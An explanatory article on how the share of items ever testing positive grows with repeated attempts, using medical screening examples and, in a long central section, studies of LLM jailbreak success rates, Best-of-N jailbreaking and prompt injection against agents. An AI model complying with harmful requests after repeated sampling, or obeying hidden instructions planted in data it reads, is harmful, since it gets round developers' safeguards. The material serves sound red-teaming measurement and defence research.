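# Reporting rates of positive results when the same item is tested repeatedly

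## Items, attempts and the different shares that can be reported

Doctors, laboratories, anti-doping agencies and people who probe AI systems often test the same item several times and count it as positive if any result is positive. A patient who gives three sputum specimens counts as a tuberculosis case if the bacterium turns up in any of them. A harmful request counts as a successful attack if a chatbot refuses it nine times and answers it the tenth. Because a later negative never cancels an earlier positive, the share of positives in a fixed group of patients or requests can rise with more tests but cannot fall. It may rise even when the patients and the chatbot have not changed. Two percentages can therefore differ simply because one group of testers tested each item more times.

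An *item* is the thing being tested, such as a person, a specimen, or a harmful request put to an AI system. An *attempt* is one test of one item, with one recorded result. In medicine, an attempt may be a single test or a whole screening round. The *attempt budget* is the maximum number of attempts the testers allow per item. The *stopping rule* determines when they stop testing an item, for instance after its first positive result.

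### One record, three shares

The invented record below lists the results for five items in the order the testers obtained them. A plus sign marks a positive result and a minus sign a negative one.

| Item | Results in order | Attempts | Positive results | Ever positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | − − | 2 | 0 | no |
| B | + + | 2 | 2 | yes |
| C | − − − | 3 | 0 | no |
| D | − − − − + | 5 | 1 | yes |
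| E | − − − + − + − + | 8 | 3 | yes |
| All | | 20 | 6 | 3 of 5 |

Six of the 20 attempts (30%) gave a positive result; this is the *per-attempt rate*. Three of the five items (60%) were positive at least once. Dividing those three items by the 20 attempts gives 15%.

A result drawn at random from the testers' log has a 30% chance of being positive. Item E counts four times as much as item A in that figure because the testers tried it four times as often. The 60% is useful for questions about items, such as how many patients to call back or how many forbidden requests got through at least once, but it doesn't show how many attempts the testers made. The 15% measures yield, the number of items found positive per attempt, which matters to a laboratory with a limited supply of tests. It equals the 60% divided by four, the average number of attempts per item, so it could not have exceeded 25%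 in this record even if all five items had turned positive.

Suppose the testers make eight more attempts on item A, and one is positive. The per-attempt rate falls from 30% to 25% (7 of 28), the share of items ever positive rises from 60% to 80% (4 of 5), and the yield falls from 15% to 14% (4 of 28). Although item A has not changed, a spokesperson could accurately announce either a decline or an increase, depending on which figure they chose.

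The 60% also does not correspond to a fixed number of attempts, since item A had two and item E had eight. The *ever-positive share at k* removes this ambiguity because it is the share of items with at least one positive result in k attempts each. The original record allows a direct calculation only for k = 1 and k = 2, because the testers stopped testing items A and B after two attempts. The share is one item in five, or 20%, in both cases.

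Public health officials faced the same choice during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Understanding Percent Positivity*, a post by the local health department Public Health Madison & Dane County, calls the three fractions "test over test", "people over people" and "people over test". In one of its examples, ten people take 13 tests, and three of them get four positive results between them. The positivity is 31% (4/13), 30% (3/10) or 23% (3/13), depending on the fraction used.

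### What a positive result can stand for

The conclusions a reader may draw from these sums depend on what a plus sign stands for, even though the arithmetic is the same in every case. A positive may reflect a state that was there all along, an event that took place during that attempt, or a test error.

Whether a patient has tuberculosis does not change over the days in which a hospital collects specimens. Kanokogi, Urabe and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental diagnostic yield of consecutive sputum nucleic acid amplification tests*, studied 290 patients with tuberculosis of the lungs at a Tokyo hospital. The laboratory tested up to three sputum specimens per patient for the bacterium's genetic material. The first specimen identified 154 of the 290 patients (53.1%), the first two together 183 (63.1%), and all three 195 (67.2%). A specimen from an infected patient may hold too few bacteria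 for the test to detect, so chance affects whether the test finds the disease, not whether the patient has it. All 290 patients were ill before the first test, so more specimens could at most have brought the count closer to 290.

When a language model complies with a harmful request, by contrast, the compliance did not exist before that attempt, and each further attempt is a new chance for it to happen. The *item success probability*, written p, is the chance that one attempt on a given item is positive. For a patient with tuberculosis, this is the chance that one specimen reveals the disease, and for a request, it is the chance that the model complies on that attempt. If attempts are independent and p stays the same, the chance of at least one positive in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which approaches 1 as k grows for any p above zero. The ever-positive share is then limited only by the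 share of items with p above zero, and that limit has little practical interest if some of those probabilities are one in a million. Two testers may correctly report different shares because one made ten attempts per item and the other made a hundred.

False positives can accumulate too when a test is repeated. The Tokyo laboratory also examined the specimens under a microscope, an older method than the genetic test. Among 3,761 patients without tuberculosis, Kanokogi and colleagues counted 115 with a false positive after one specimen, 169 after two and 192 after three. The genetic test gave a false positive for one patient in the same group, and the second and third specimens added none.

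The *false positive rate* is the chance that a truly negative case is recorded as positive in one attempt, and the *true positive rate* is the same chance for a truly positive case. Even when the false positive rate is low, most positives can be false if true cases are rare. *Comparative Effectiveness of Single vs Repeated Rapid SARS-CoV-2 Antigen Testing* reports 623 positives among 179,127 rapid tests in a workplace screening programme, and a laboratory test showed that 385 of them (62%) were false.

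Some errors recur each time the same person is tested. Galipeau, Xavier and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous false positive results by SARS-CoV-2 rapid antigen testing*, describe a woman who repeatedly tested positive on one company's rapid test, although laboratory and blood tests ruled out an active infection. Because this kind of error stays with the person, repeating the same test seems to confirm the first result, and only a different test can expose the error.

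### Why the same prompt can get different answers

*Red teaming* means trying to make an AI system behave in ways its developer forbids, to find weaknesses. A tester sends a request, sometimes in altered form, and a *judge* decides whether the response counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for refusal phrases, or a second language model with written instructions. Testers usually summarise the results as an *attack success rate* (ASR).

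The term "attack success rate" (ASR) is used for more than one of the shares above. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that it suggests a fraction of attacks, whereas published rates reflect the fraction of attack goals that the attacker met, with each goal counted once regardless of the number of attempts. When the items are harmful requests and a positive is a judged success, the ever-positive share at k is the ASR@k, and ASR@1 is the one-attempt case. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, treats single-attempt and multi-attempt rates as different *estimands*, the exact population quantities that reported numbers estimate. Some papers report two versions. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) gives both successes divided by attempted attacks and the share of its search rounds with at least one success.

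The number of attempts matters for AI systems because language models usually sample their answers. A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens; at temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely one. Each token affects the probabilities of those that follow, so a different draw early on can turn a refusal into an answer.

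In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often four small open models responded differently to the same harmful prompt. Each model received 876 prompts 20 times each, with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws) at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts led to responses with different labels. One request for a copyrighted passage led to ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. Even at temperature zero, the label varied between seeds for 5% to 12% of the prompts. Larsen attributes this variation to small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations and to inconsistent labelling by the judge.

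In these percentages, a change from refusal to a partial answer counts as much as a change from refusal to full compliance. In the model that Larsen examined most closely, requests for copyrighted text were much less stable than any other kind. The share of prompts with a changed label is also an "at least once" share, because a prompt is included if just one of its 20 labels deviates. More repetitions could only have raised this share or left it unchanged.

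Larger models also show this kind of variation. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers attacked the agent by hiding instructions in data it would read. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the average success rate over five malicious tasks rose from 57% to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times.

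The shares that could be reported from a large public contest differed much more. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 464 participants who tried to steer 13 AI models with hidden instructions of the same general type. After the organisers removed duplicates, there were 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, a per-attempt rate of 3.2%. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to ask for a verdict. They asked for one 67,634 times, and 12.8% of those submissions succeeded. If the model is the item, the ever-positive share is 13 out of 13, or 100%. Participants also chose freely which models and scenarios to attack, so the attempts were unequal from the start.

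A chance event and a judge's error can be hard to tell apart in such data. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open model, 100 times in the same wording. The success rate was 100% when judged by a program that looked only for refusal phrases, 80% by a trained classifier, and 50% by a larger language model with detailed scoring criteria. The 100% means that every request had at least one answer without a listed refusal phrase, and some of the answers were incoherent text that contained words from the request. Reading by hand gave about 42%, which Nguyen and colleagues call informal because the reader had no fixed criteria.

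They suspect that part of the remainder is real, and that safety training had made the unsafe behaviour rarer without removing it. If so, repeated sampling would resemble the extra sputum specimen, because it would reveal a tendency the model already had. They don't rule out that the additional successes arise largely because repeated sampling produces more odd text, which gives the judge more chances to err. The agreement between 50% and 42% supports their suspicion only a little, because the manual figure was obtained so loosely.

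A reader of such a percentage needs to know how it depends on the number of attempts, and therefore what it would have been with five attempts per item, or with 500. The reader also needs to know whether it can serve as a rate of harm. A judged success is a fact about a response, but the damage that follows also depends on what the response contains, who asked for it and how often people ask. The malicious tasks that CAISI tested ranged from sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient to copying and deleting a user's largest files and demanding a ransom, and each counted as one success. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes the related criticism that earlier research on unstable answers offers no way to estimate how many failures to expect at a realistic volume of use.

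## How the share of positive items grows with the number of attempts

If each attempt is positive with probability p, it is negative with probability 1 − p. When attempts are independent, meaning the result of one does not change the chances of the next, these probabilities multiply, so the chance of k negatives in a row is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one positive is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k.

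For an item with p = 1%, the chance of at least one positive is 9.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that it reaches 98% after 392 attempts, and point out that testers can therefore raise the success rate of any attack by repeating it. At first, the chance grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, so ten attempts are nearly ten times as likely as one to produce a positive. Later attempts add less because the item has probably turned positive already. The chance that it is still negative falls exponentially, halving every 69 attempts.

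### Items with different chances

A test set usually contains easy and hard items, so p varies between items. The ever-positive share at k is 1 minus the average of (1 − p)^k over all items. Averaging p first and then using the single-item formula gives too high a share for any k above 1, unless all items have the same p.

The three hypothetical systems below show how large the error can be. All have a per-attempt rate of 1% when every item gets the same number of attempts. In the even system, each item has a probability p = 0.01 of testing positive on each attempt. In the half-immune system, half of the items have p = 0.02 and the other half never test positive. In the all-or-nothing system, one item in a hundred tests positive on every attempt and the others never do.

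| Attempts per item | Even | Half-immune | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.4% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 50.0% | 1.0% |

A tester who made one attempt per item could not tell these systems apart. The even and half-immune systems still look alike at ten attempts, and the gap between them is obvious only at 100.

The even and all-or-nothing systems are also the two extremes. If attempts are independent and the average p is m, the share at k attempts can range from m, when every item is either always positive or never positive, to 1 − (1 − m)^k, when all items have the same p. A one-attempt rate of 1% is thus compatible with anything from 1% to 63% at 100 attempts. At k = 2, the share falls short of the upper limit by exactly the variance of p, a measure of how widely p differs between items.

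The growth slows because the easy items turn positive early, so the items still negative are increasingly the hard ones. In the even system, an item that has failed 100 times still has a 1% chance of turning positive on the next attempt. In the half-immune system, most items still negative after 100 attempts are immune, and the average chance across all those still negative has dropped to 0.23%.

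Medical tests show the same slowdown. If every patient in the Tokyo tuberculosis study by Kanokogi and colleagues had had the same 53.1% chance of being identified by each specimen, three specimens would have identified 90% of them, not 67.2%. Some of the gap may come from patients who gave fewer than three specimens. But a patient who coughs up few bacteria on one day probably does so the next day too, which would lower the figure even if every patient had given three specimens.

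The formula also cannot recover each request's p from a single share. If half of a set of requests succeed at least once in 100 attempts, every request may have p = 0.7%, or half may succeed on every attempt and the rest on none. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their best-of-100 rates do not estimate the probability that one response is unsafe. They found low success rates with a single response per request, which rules out the second possibility in their data, but many mixtures of probabilities between the two remain possible.

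### Rankings that reverse

In another system, 5% of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, so the share that succeed at least once stays at 5% however many attempts are made. In the even system, that share is 1% after one attempt, 4.9% after five, 5.9% after six and 63% after 100. A developer who worries about users who try once would therefore prefer the even system, and one who worries about persistent attackers would prefer the other.

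Reversals of this kind occur in real data. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They made 10,000 attempts per request, enough to measure the ASR directly for budgets of up to 1,000 attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that varies the request at random had a lower ASR than ADV-LLM, an attack that uses a specially trained model, at one attempt but a higher one at 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the random attack had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%, according to the same judge.

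Based on one-attempt rates alone, defenders would have had reason to concentrate on ADV-LLM. Feng and colleagues argue that the rate after many attempts is a better measure of operational risk, because attackers can automate their attempts. Their argument depends on who the attackers are and the resources each attempt takes. The ranking of the attacks reverses either way, so any such ranking needs to state the number of attempts it applies to.

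### The measured curve

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) introduced the random attack in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* and measured how the ASR grows with the number of attempts. Best-of-N means that the attacker makes up to N attempts and needs only one success. With up to 10,000 attempts on each of the same 159 HarmBench requests, the ASR reached 89% on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 100 attempts, the figures were 50% and 41%. A single attempt with the plain request succeeded on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for only one of the 159 requests (0.6%). People reviewed every response that the automatic judge had flagged, and they counted a response as a success even if it gave only part of the harmful information.

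Some of the requests must have been far harder than others. If every request had had the same p, an ASR of 41% at 100 attempts would imply a p of about 0.5% and an ASR above 99% at 1,000 attempts, but the measured ASR was only 78% at 10,000.

Hughes and colleagues found that, for many models, the negative logarithm of the ASR followed a *power law*, meaning that multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor always divides this quantity by another fixed factor. When the ASR is high, the quantity is close to the share of requests that are still unsuccessful. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it fell by a factor of 3.6, from 0.89 at 100 attempts to 0.25 at 10,000. If the power law held exactly, the ASR would have been about 62% at 1,000 attempts and would reach about 88% at 100,000. Hughes and colleagues say the trend suggests that any request would eventually succeed, but that the behaviour at much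 larger numbers of attempts still needs to be confirmed.

The curve also depends on what counts as another attempt. When the testers repeated the plain request 500 times at temperature zero, the ASR hardly rose. Repeating it at temperature one raised the ASR more, and randomly varying the request raised it further. With random variation, the ASR at 500 attempts was between 24% and 68% on three leading models, 3.5 to 22 times the ASR from plain repetition.

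### How exponential curves add up to a power law

The formula for a single item predicts that the chance of no success falls exponentially with the number of attempts, which in the long run is much faster than any power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this prediction against the records of Hughes and colleagues and data on the Pythia family of language models attempting 128 mathematics problems. The fall was exponential on individual requests and problems, and the power law appeared only in the average across them.

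Their explanation rests on the items with a very small chance p of turning positive on each attempt. After k attempts, nearly all items with p well above 1/k have turned positive, while few with p well below 1/k have. The share still negative is therefore roughly the share of items with p below 1/k. Raising k from 100 to 1,000 turns most of the items with p between 0.001 and 0.01 positive, but leaves most of those with smaller p negative. If the set includes items with ever smaller p in the right proportions, the share still negative falls slowly, even though each item becomes nearly certain to turn positive with enough attempts.

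For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of items, the share still negative after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), or 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. An item with p = 0.5 has practically no chance of staying negative through 99 attempts. Almost all the items in the remaining 1% have a p of at most a few hundredths.

Suppose that for small p the density of items (the number of items per unit of p) is proportional to p^(a − 1), with a greater than zero. The share of items with p below 1/k is then proportional to k^(−a). For large k, the share of items still negative after k attempts is also proportional to k^(−a). Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) give a short derivation in *More Bang for the Buck*. They replace p by z/k in the average of (1 − p)^k. For large k, (1 − z/k)^k approaches e^(−z), and the factor k^(−a) comes out in front. Schaeffer and colleagues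 also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law at large k requires this shape of density near zero. The values of p for the majority of items do not affect the exponent a.

The one exception to the rule was Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, on which the distance from full success fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request succeeded on this model within the permitted number of attempts, so the set had no extremely hard requests to slow the rise in the average. This explanation fits their theory, but Hughes and colleagues describe a plateau for Llama 3 at large numbers of attempts, which they attribute to human reviewers overturning some of the automatic judge's verdicts. The shape of the end of the curve is therefore uncertain.

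No finite set of requests can follow a power law indefinitely. Among 159 requests, the hardest one that can still succeed has some small chance p of success per attempt. Once the number of attempts k is far above 1/p, the share of requests that can succeed but have not yet done so shrinks exponentially. A measured power law can therefore describe only a limited range of attempt budgets, and the length of that range depends on how many very hard requests the set happens to contain. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark designers help create the pattern by choosing tasks with a broad spread of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to take an interest in results that show a power law.

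### The Beta mixture

To turn this explanation into a formula for every k, one has to assume a complete distribution of p. Feng and colleagues use the *Beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. Its density is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1), and its mean, which is the ASR@1, is a/(a + b). When a is below 1, items pile up near p = 0. They assume that each request draws its own p from this distribution and that all attempts on it are independent. The exact result is

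ASR@k = 1 − [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + k)/Γ(a + b + k)],

where Γ is the Gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole. Schaeffer and colleagues derive the same expression.

In this model, the average chance that a request succeeds on the next attempt after j failures is a/(a + b + j). This chance falls with each failure because requests that have failed repeatedly are more likely to be hard. For the random attack on GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues estimate a = 0.37 and b = 2.14, which gives an average chance of 15% on the first attempt, 3% after ten failures and 0.4% after a hundred. For ADV-LLM, with a = 0.16 and b = 0.44, the same chances are 27%, 1.5% and 0.2%. ADV-LLM starts higher but succeeds on its easy requests sooner, leaving mostly hard ones, which explains the reversal. With these rounded parameters, the two curves cross at nine attempts, somewhat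 earlier than the 15 at which Feng and colleagues report the random attack ahead.

For large k, the exact expression simplifies to

ASR@k ≈ 1 − [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] × k^(−a).

Feng and colleagues call this their scaling law. They show that with about 20 or more attempts, it differs from the exact expression by less than roughly one percentage point when a is below 1 and b is below 2. Eight of their 12 estimates of b are above 2, and for these cases they suggest correcting the law by replacing k with k + b + (a − 1)/2. The exponent a determines how fast the share grows when the number of attempts is large, and the factor in front of k^(−a) determines the level.

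The ASR grows more slowly when the exponent a is smaller. With a = 0.37, ten times as many attempts leave 43% of the unsuccessful requests still unsuccessful, compared with 69% when a = 0.16. Feng and colleagues write in one sentence that risk grows rapidly when a is small and that a high ASR then needs surprisingly few attempts, but their own equations show the opposite. Under the scaling law, the random attack would need about 6,000 attempts per request to reach an ASR of 95% on GPT-4.1-mini, while ADV-LLM, which has the smaller exponent, would need roughly 20 million. The sentence seems to be a mistake, and none of their other results depend on it.

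Like the ranking of attacks, the ranking of models can change with the number of attempts. Under the random attack, the estimated parameters imply an ASR@1 of about 5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 15% for GPT-4.1-mini, so Llama appears safer at one attempt. But Llama's exponent is larger (0.81), and at 1,000 attempts its measured ASR was 97.6%, compared with 92.6% for GPT-4.1-mini. With a different judge, Llama again started far lower but did not quite overtake GPT-4.1-mini, reaching 88.0% against 88.6%.

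An item with success probability p needs 1/p attempts on average to produce its first positive. Meir and colleagues show that when the exponent a is below 1, the average of 1/p over all items is infinite, because the hardest items dominate it. They consider this the common case for language models, and ten of the 12 exponents that Feng and colleagues estimate are below 1. In any real test set the average is finite unless some items can never succeed, but it depends so heavily on a few hard items that readers would learn little about a typical request from a "mean number of attempts until success".

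### Items that never succeed

A Beta distribution assumes that no item has p exactly equal to zero. Every request would then eventually succeed, so the formula pushes the ASR towards 100% as the number of attempts grows, whatever the data look like. This assumption may be wrong, because a filter that blocks certain requests before they reach the model could make p permanently zero for those requests.

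Feng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe an extension in which a fraction of the requests can never succeed. The ASR then levels off at the share of requests that can succeed, which is 50% in the invented half-immune system. Their main results do not use this extension. When they tested the plain Beta assumption on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, nine passed, one was marginal and two failed. They attribute the three doubtful results to borderline test values or to an unusually large number of requests with success rates near 0 or 1.

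Some measured curves do flatten well below 100%. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) gives success rates for the Best-of-N attack on Llama 2-7B, with and without added defences:

| Attempts per request | No added defence | Defence "RT" | Defence "CAT" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 91.4% | 40.7% | 17.3% |
| 2,400 | 96.3% | 53.3% | 19.2% |
| 3,600 | 98.0% | 56.9% | 20.6% |
| 4,800 | 98.0% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
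| 6,000 | 98.0% | 58.0% | 21.9% |
| 7,200 | 98.0% | 58.0% | 22.0% |

The curve for the RT defence is hard to reconcile with a power law. Its share of unsuccessful requests fell from 59.3% to 46.7% when the attempts doubled from 1,200 to 2,400. If it had kept falling by the same factor with each doubling, the ASR would have reached 68% at 7,200 attempts, ten points above the measured figure. The CAT curve looks even flatter, but the same calculation gives an ASR of 22.1%, almost exactly the measured figure. That curve can be explained equally well by a very small exponent or by a group of requests that never succeed.

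Even the RT curve does not prove that the remaining requests were impossible. The final rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests a set of 50 requests, where a single late success would raise the curve by two points. A request with p of one in 100,000 would also most likely have no successes after 7,200 attempts. Record keeping can cause plateaus too. Hughes and colleagues stopped testing a request once the automatic judge reported a success. If a human reviewer later rejected that success, they counted the request as a failure without giving it the remaining attempts. They say that this caused the plateaus for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, and that those plateaus wrongly suggest a limit.

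Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, also objects to the power law itself, arguing that the exponent rises as the number of attempts grows. He tested five open models with three to nine billion parameters on up to 400 harmful requests, with up to 10,000 attempts per request. He concludes that p follows a log-normal distribution across requests, meaning that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve. Such a distribution contains fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution with a similar centre, so the ASR approaches 100% faster than any power law. With Biroli's estimates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, his formula gives an exponent of about 0.5 at 100 attempts and about 1.5 at 10,000.

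If Biroli is right, a power law fitted to results from small budgets will predict too low an ASR at large ones. Feng and colleagues report that their predictions are more often too low than too high, and Hughes and colleagues found the same for models with a high final ASR. This agreement supports Biroli's claim, though most of his experiments disturbed the models' internal inputs and only a smaller check used altered text. He also suggests that the switch to exponential growth that other researchers reported at large budgets resulted from the limited number of requests in their sets.

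The log-normal distribution, like the Beta, has the weakness of containing no items with p equal to zero. More data from tests with few attempts per item would not show which distribution is closer to the truth, because the two differ mainly in how many items have a tiny p. With 100 attempts per item, a tester can hardly distinguish a p of one in 10,000 from a p of one in a million or zero.

### Attempts that are not independent

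The formulas so far assume that attempts on the same item are independent once its p is fixed. Repeated attempts are often similar, and then they raise the share of positive items by less than independent attempts would. Hughes and colleagues observed this when they sent a successful version of a request again and got a harmful response only about 20% of the time. Success depended partly on the wording, which stayed the same, and partly on the random sampling of the answer.

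Suppose that for some request one wording in 20 can succeed, and that such a wording does so on 20% of attempts. A randomly chosen wording then succeeds with probability 1%. A tester with 100 attempts could use them in different ways:

| How the 100 attempts are divided | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 wordings, one answer each | 63% |
| 10 wordings, ten answers each | 37% |
| One wording, 100 answers | 5% |

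Every row has the same number of attempts and the same per-attempt rate, but the chance drops because answers to the same wording tend to succeed or fail together. In the bottom row it can never exceed 5%, however many answers the tester collects. Biroli's model therefore treats the number of wordings and the number of answers per wording separately. Two laboratories that both report an "ASR at 100 attempts" may have used different numbers of each.

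Dependence between attempts can also make the share grow faster than the formula for a fixed p predicts. For example, a person who reads each refusal and improves the next attempt raises p along the way. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* distinguishes near-duplicate attempts, independently drawn variations and adaptive attacks, and treats a curve of success against budget as describing the particular attack and judge, not the model alone.

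## How test errors add up over repeated attempts

The growth formula applies to false positives as well as true ones. If a test wrongly flags a healthy person with probability f and detects an ill one with probability t, the chance of at least one positive in k independent tests is 1 − (1 − f)^k for the healthy person and 1 − (1 − t)^k for the ill one. A doctor who counts any positive result will therefore detect more ill people, but also wrongly flag more healthy ones, with every extra test. If the doctor instead requires all k tests to be positive, the chances become f^k for the healthy person and t^k for the ill one, so both fall with every extra test.

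The table below shows both effects for an invented test that detects 80% of ill people and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones.

| Rule | Ill people flagged | Healthy people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 80% | 5% |
| Any of two | 96% | 9.8% |
| Both of two | 64% | 0.3% |
| Any of three | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| At least two of three | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.01% |

Requiring two positives out of three does better than a single test in both columns, but it takes three times as many tests, and the improvement depends on the errors being independent. Suppose that 4% of healthy people always test positive because of some harmless peculiarity, like the woman with recurring false positives on a rapid COVID-19 test, and that the other false positives are due to chance. The two-out-of-three rule would then still flag about 4% of healthy people.

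### Breast screening

Large screening programmes have measured how fast false alarms accumulate. Singh, Pitkäniemi and colleagues (2016), in *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms*, followed 413,611 Finnish women whom the national breast screening programme first invited at age 50 or 51 and then every second year. The women made 2.28 million visits between 1992 and 2012, at most ten each. A mammogram counted as a false positive if the clinic recalled the woman for further assessment and she turned out not to have cancer.

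| Visit | False positives at that visit | At least one so far | If the first rate had stayed constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.07% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| 2 | 2.16% | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 1.87% | 7.9% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 1.59% | 10.9% | 18.8% |
| 8 | 1.41% | 14.8% | 28.3% |
| 10 | 2.24% | 18.2% | 34.0% |

If the first visit's rate is projected over ten visits, 34% of women would have a false positive, nearly twice the reported 18.2%. Most of the difference comes from the sharp drop in the rate after the first visit. Singh and colleagues mention that radiologists learn from a woman's earlier mammograms, which is a plausible reason for the drop. A radiologist may recall a woman at her first visit because of an unusual but harmless spot, then be reassured two years later by seeing the same spot on the old image.

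The false-positive rate also halved between the first and second visits among women without a lump, from 3.98% to 2.01%. So although lumps were associated with many more false positives, the fact that women reported them less often at later visits explains little of the drop. The figures also include women's visits after their first false positive, so the rate did not fall because women prone to false positives left the count.

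The 18.2% comes from multiplying the chances of avoiding a false positive at each visit, which assumes that the visits are independent. Singh and colleagues obtained 15.9% when they counted only each woman's first false positive. The two figures would agree if the visits were independent, so the gap suggests that some women are prone to repeated false positives. The lower figure is therefore probably closer to the share of women who had at least one. Singh and colleagues consider the gap small enough to treat the visits as independent. The risk did vary between women, with a cumulative figure of 45.2% among those who had ever reported a lump and 17.2% among those who had not.

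The programme also had a confirmation step. Recalled women had further examinations, often more mammograms, an ultrasound scan and a needle biopsy, and the clinic referred them to hospital only if these also pointed to cancer. After ten visits, the cumulative probability of a false referral was 1.5%, so the confirmation step had removed more than nine-tenths of the false alarms, which it could do because it used different tests. The cumulative probability of a cancer diagnosis was 5.7%. The study did not track cancers found between visits in women the clinic had recalled but not referred, so it cannot show how many cancers the confirmation step missed.

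Most of the other European estimates collected by Singh and colleagues are a little higher than Finland's: a projected 20.4% after ten visits in Spain, 23% in Norway, and 20.5% after seven rounds in a British trial. American figures are much higher. Among 88,455 American women first screened between 1996 and 2010, the estimate was 41.9% after eight screens. Singh and colleagues also include the early study by Elmore, Barton and colleagues (1998) among the American studies that found a much higher risk. They suggest that programme organisation, the age at first screening, the interval between screens and the definition of a recall may explain the difference. The mammograms behind two countries' cumulative false positive rates may therefore not be equally accurate, even when the number of visits is the same.

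### Bowel screening and a lifetime of tests

A person with a positive stool test for bowel cancer normally has a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Repeating the stool test may find a growth that an earlier test missed, but it can also produce false positives. To estimate these, *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening* (Haug and Coupé, 2020) simulated a group of people year by year from age 20 until death. It counted a positive result as false if the person had neither cancer nor an adenoma, a benign growth that can become cancerous. The figures below are for a test with a false positive rate of 2% and for people who attend every screening from age 50 to 74.

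| Interval | Simple formula | Model: people free of growths at 50 | Model: all 50-year-olds | All 50-year-olds, lower rate after a negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years (13 tests) | 23% | about 18% | 15.1% | 8.9% |
| One year (25 tests) | 40% | about 30% | 26.3% | 15.5% |

The simple formula gives a higher figure than the model because it assumes that everyone stays alive and free of growths for all 13 or 25 tests. In the model, some people die and others develop growths, after which a positive result is no longer false. Only about 54% of those free of growths at 50 are still free of them at 74. The formula would give roughly the model's 18% after ten tests and its 30% after 18 tests. The share of all 50-year-olds who get a false positive is lower still because that group includes people who already had growths at 50.

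For the last column, Haug and Coupé reduced the false positive rate from 2% to 1% for anyone with an earlier correct negative. They did this because other studies had found fewer false positives in the second round than in the first, perhaps because people with a series of negatives are less prone to test positive. This change cut the cumulative figures by about 40%, so the assumption about repeated errors matters nearly as much as the choice between testing every year and every two years.

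The main version of the model agrees well with the longest real record that Haug and Coupé found. In north-eastern Italy, researchers estimated that 91 to 98 of every 1,000 people who attended five rounds would have a false positive. For a false positive rate of 2.5%, the model gives 89 and the simple formula gives 119. This comparison covers ten years of screening, and the model's predictions for the remaining 14 years are untested.

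False alarms also accumulate across different tests. In *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result*, White and Algeri (2023) applied the formula to American screening guidelines for five cancers and six sexually transmitted diseases, with error rates from 116 studies. They estimated that 85.5% of healthy women who don't smoke and have no pregnancies would have at least one false positive in their lifetime. The estimate for men was 38.9%, or 74.2% if they had routine prostate tests.

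White and Algeri describe these estimates as lower bounds because they left out personal risk factors, such as a family history of cancer, that can lead to more screening. But the estimates may be too high because they also assumed that tests are independent and have a constant error rate. Doing the same would have nearly doubled the Finnish figure. The overstatement may be smaller here because they used average rates from many studies rather than the higher rate of a first visit.

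### One athlete, many samples

In sports doping, the item may be a single athlete. Suppose a cyclist who has not doped gives eight samples during a three-week race. If the test has a false positive rate of 1%, the chance of at least one positive is 7.7%. At a rate of 5%, it is 34%. An official who announces the one positive sample and cites the 1% rate is ignoring the seven other chances for an error.

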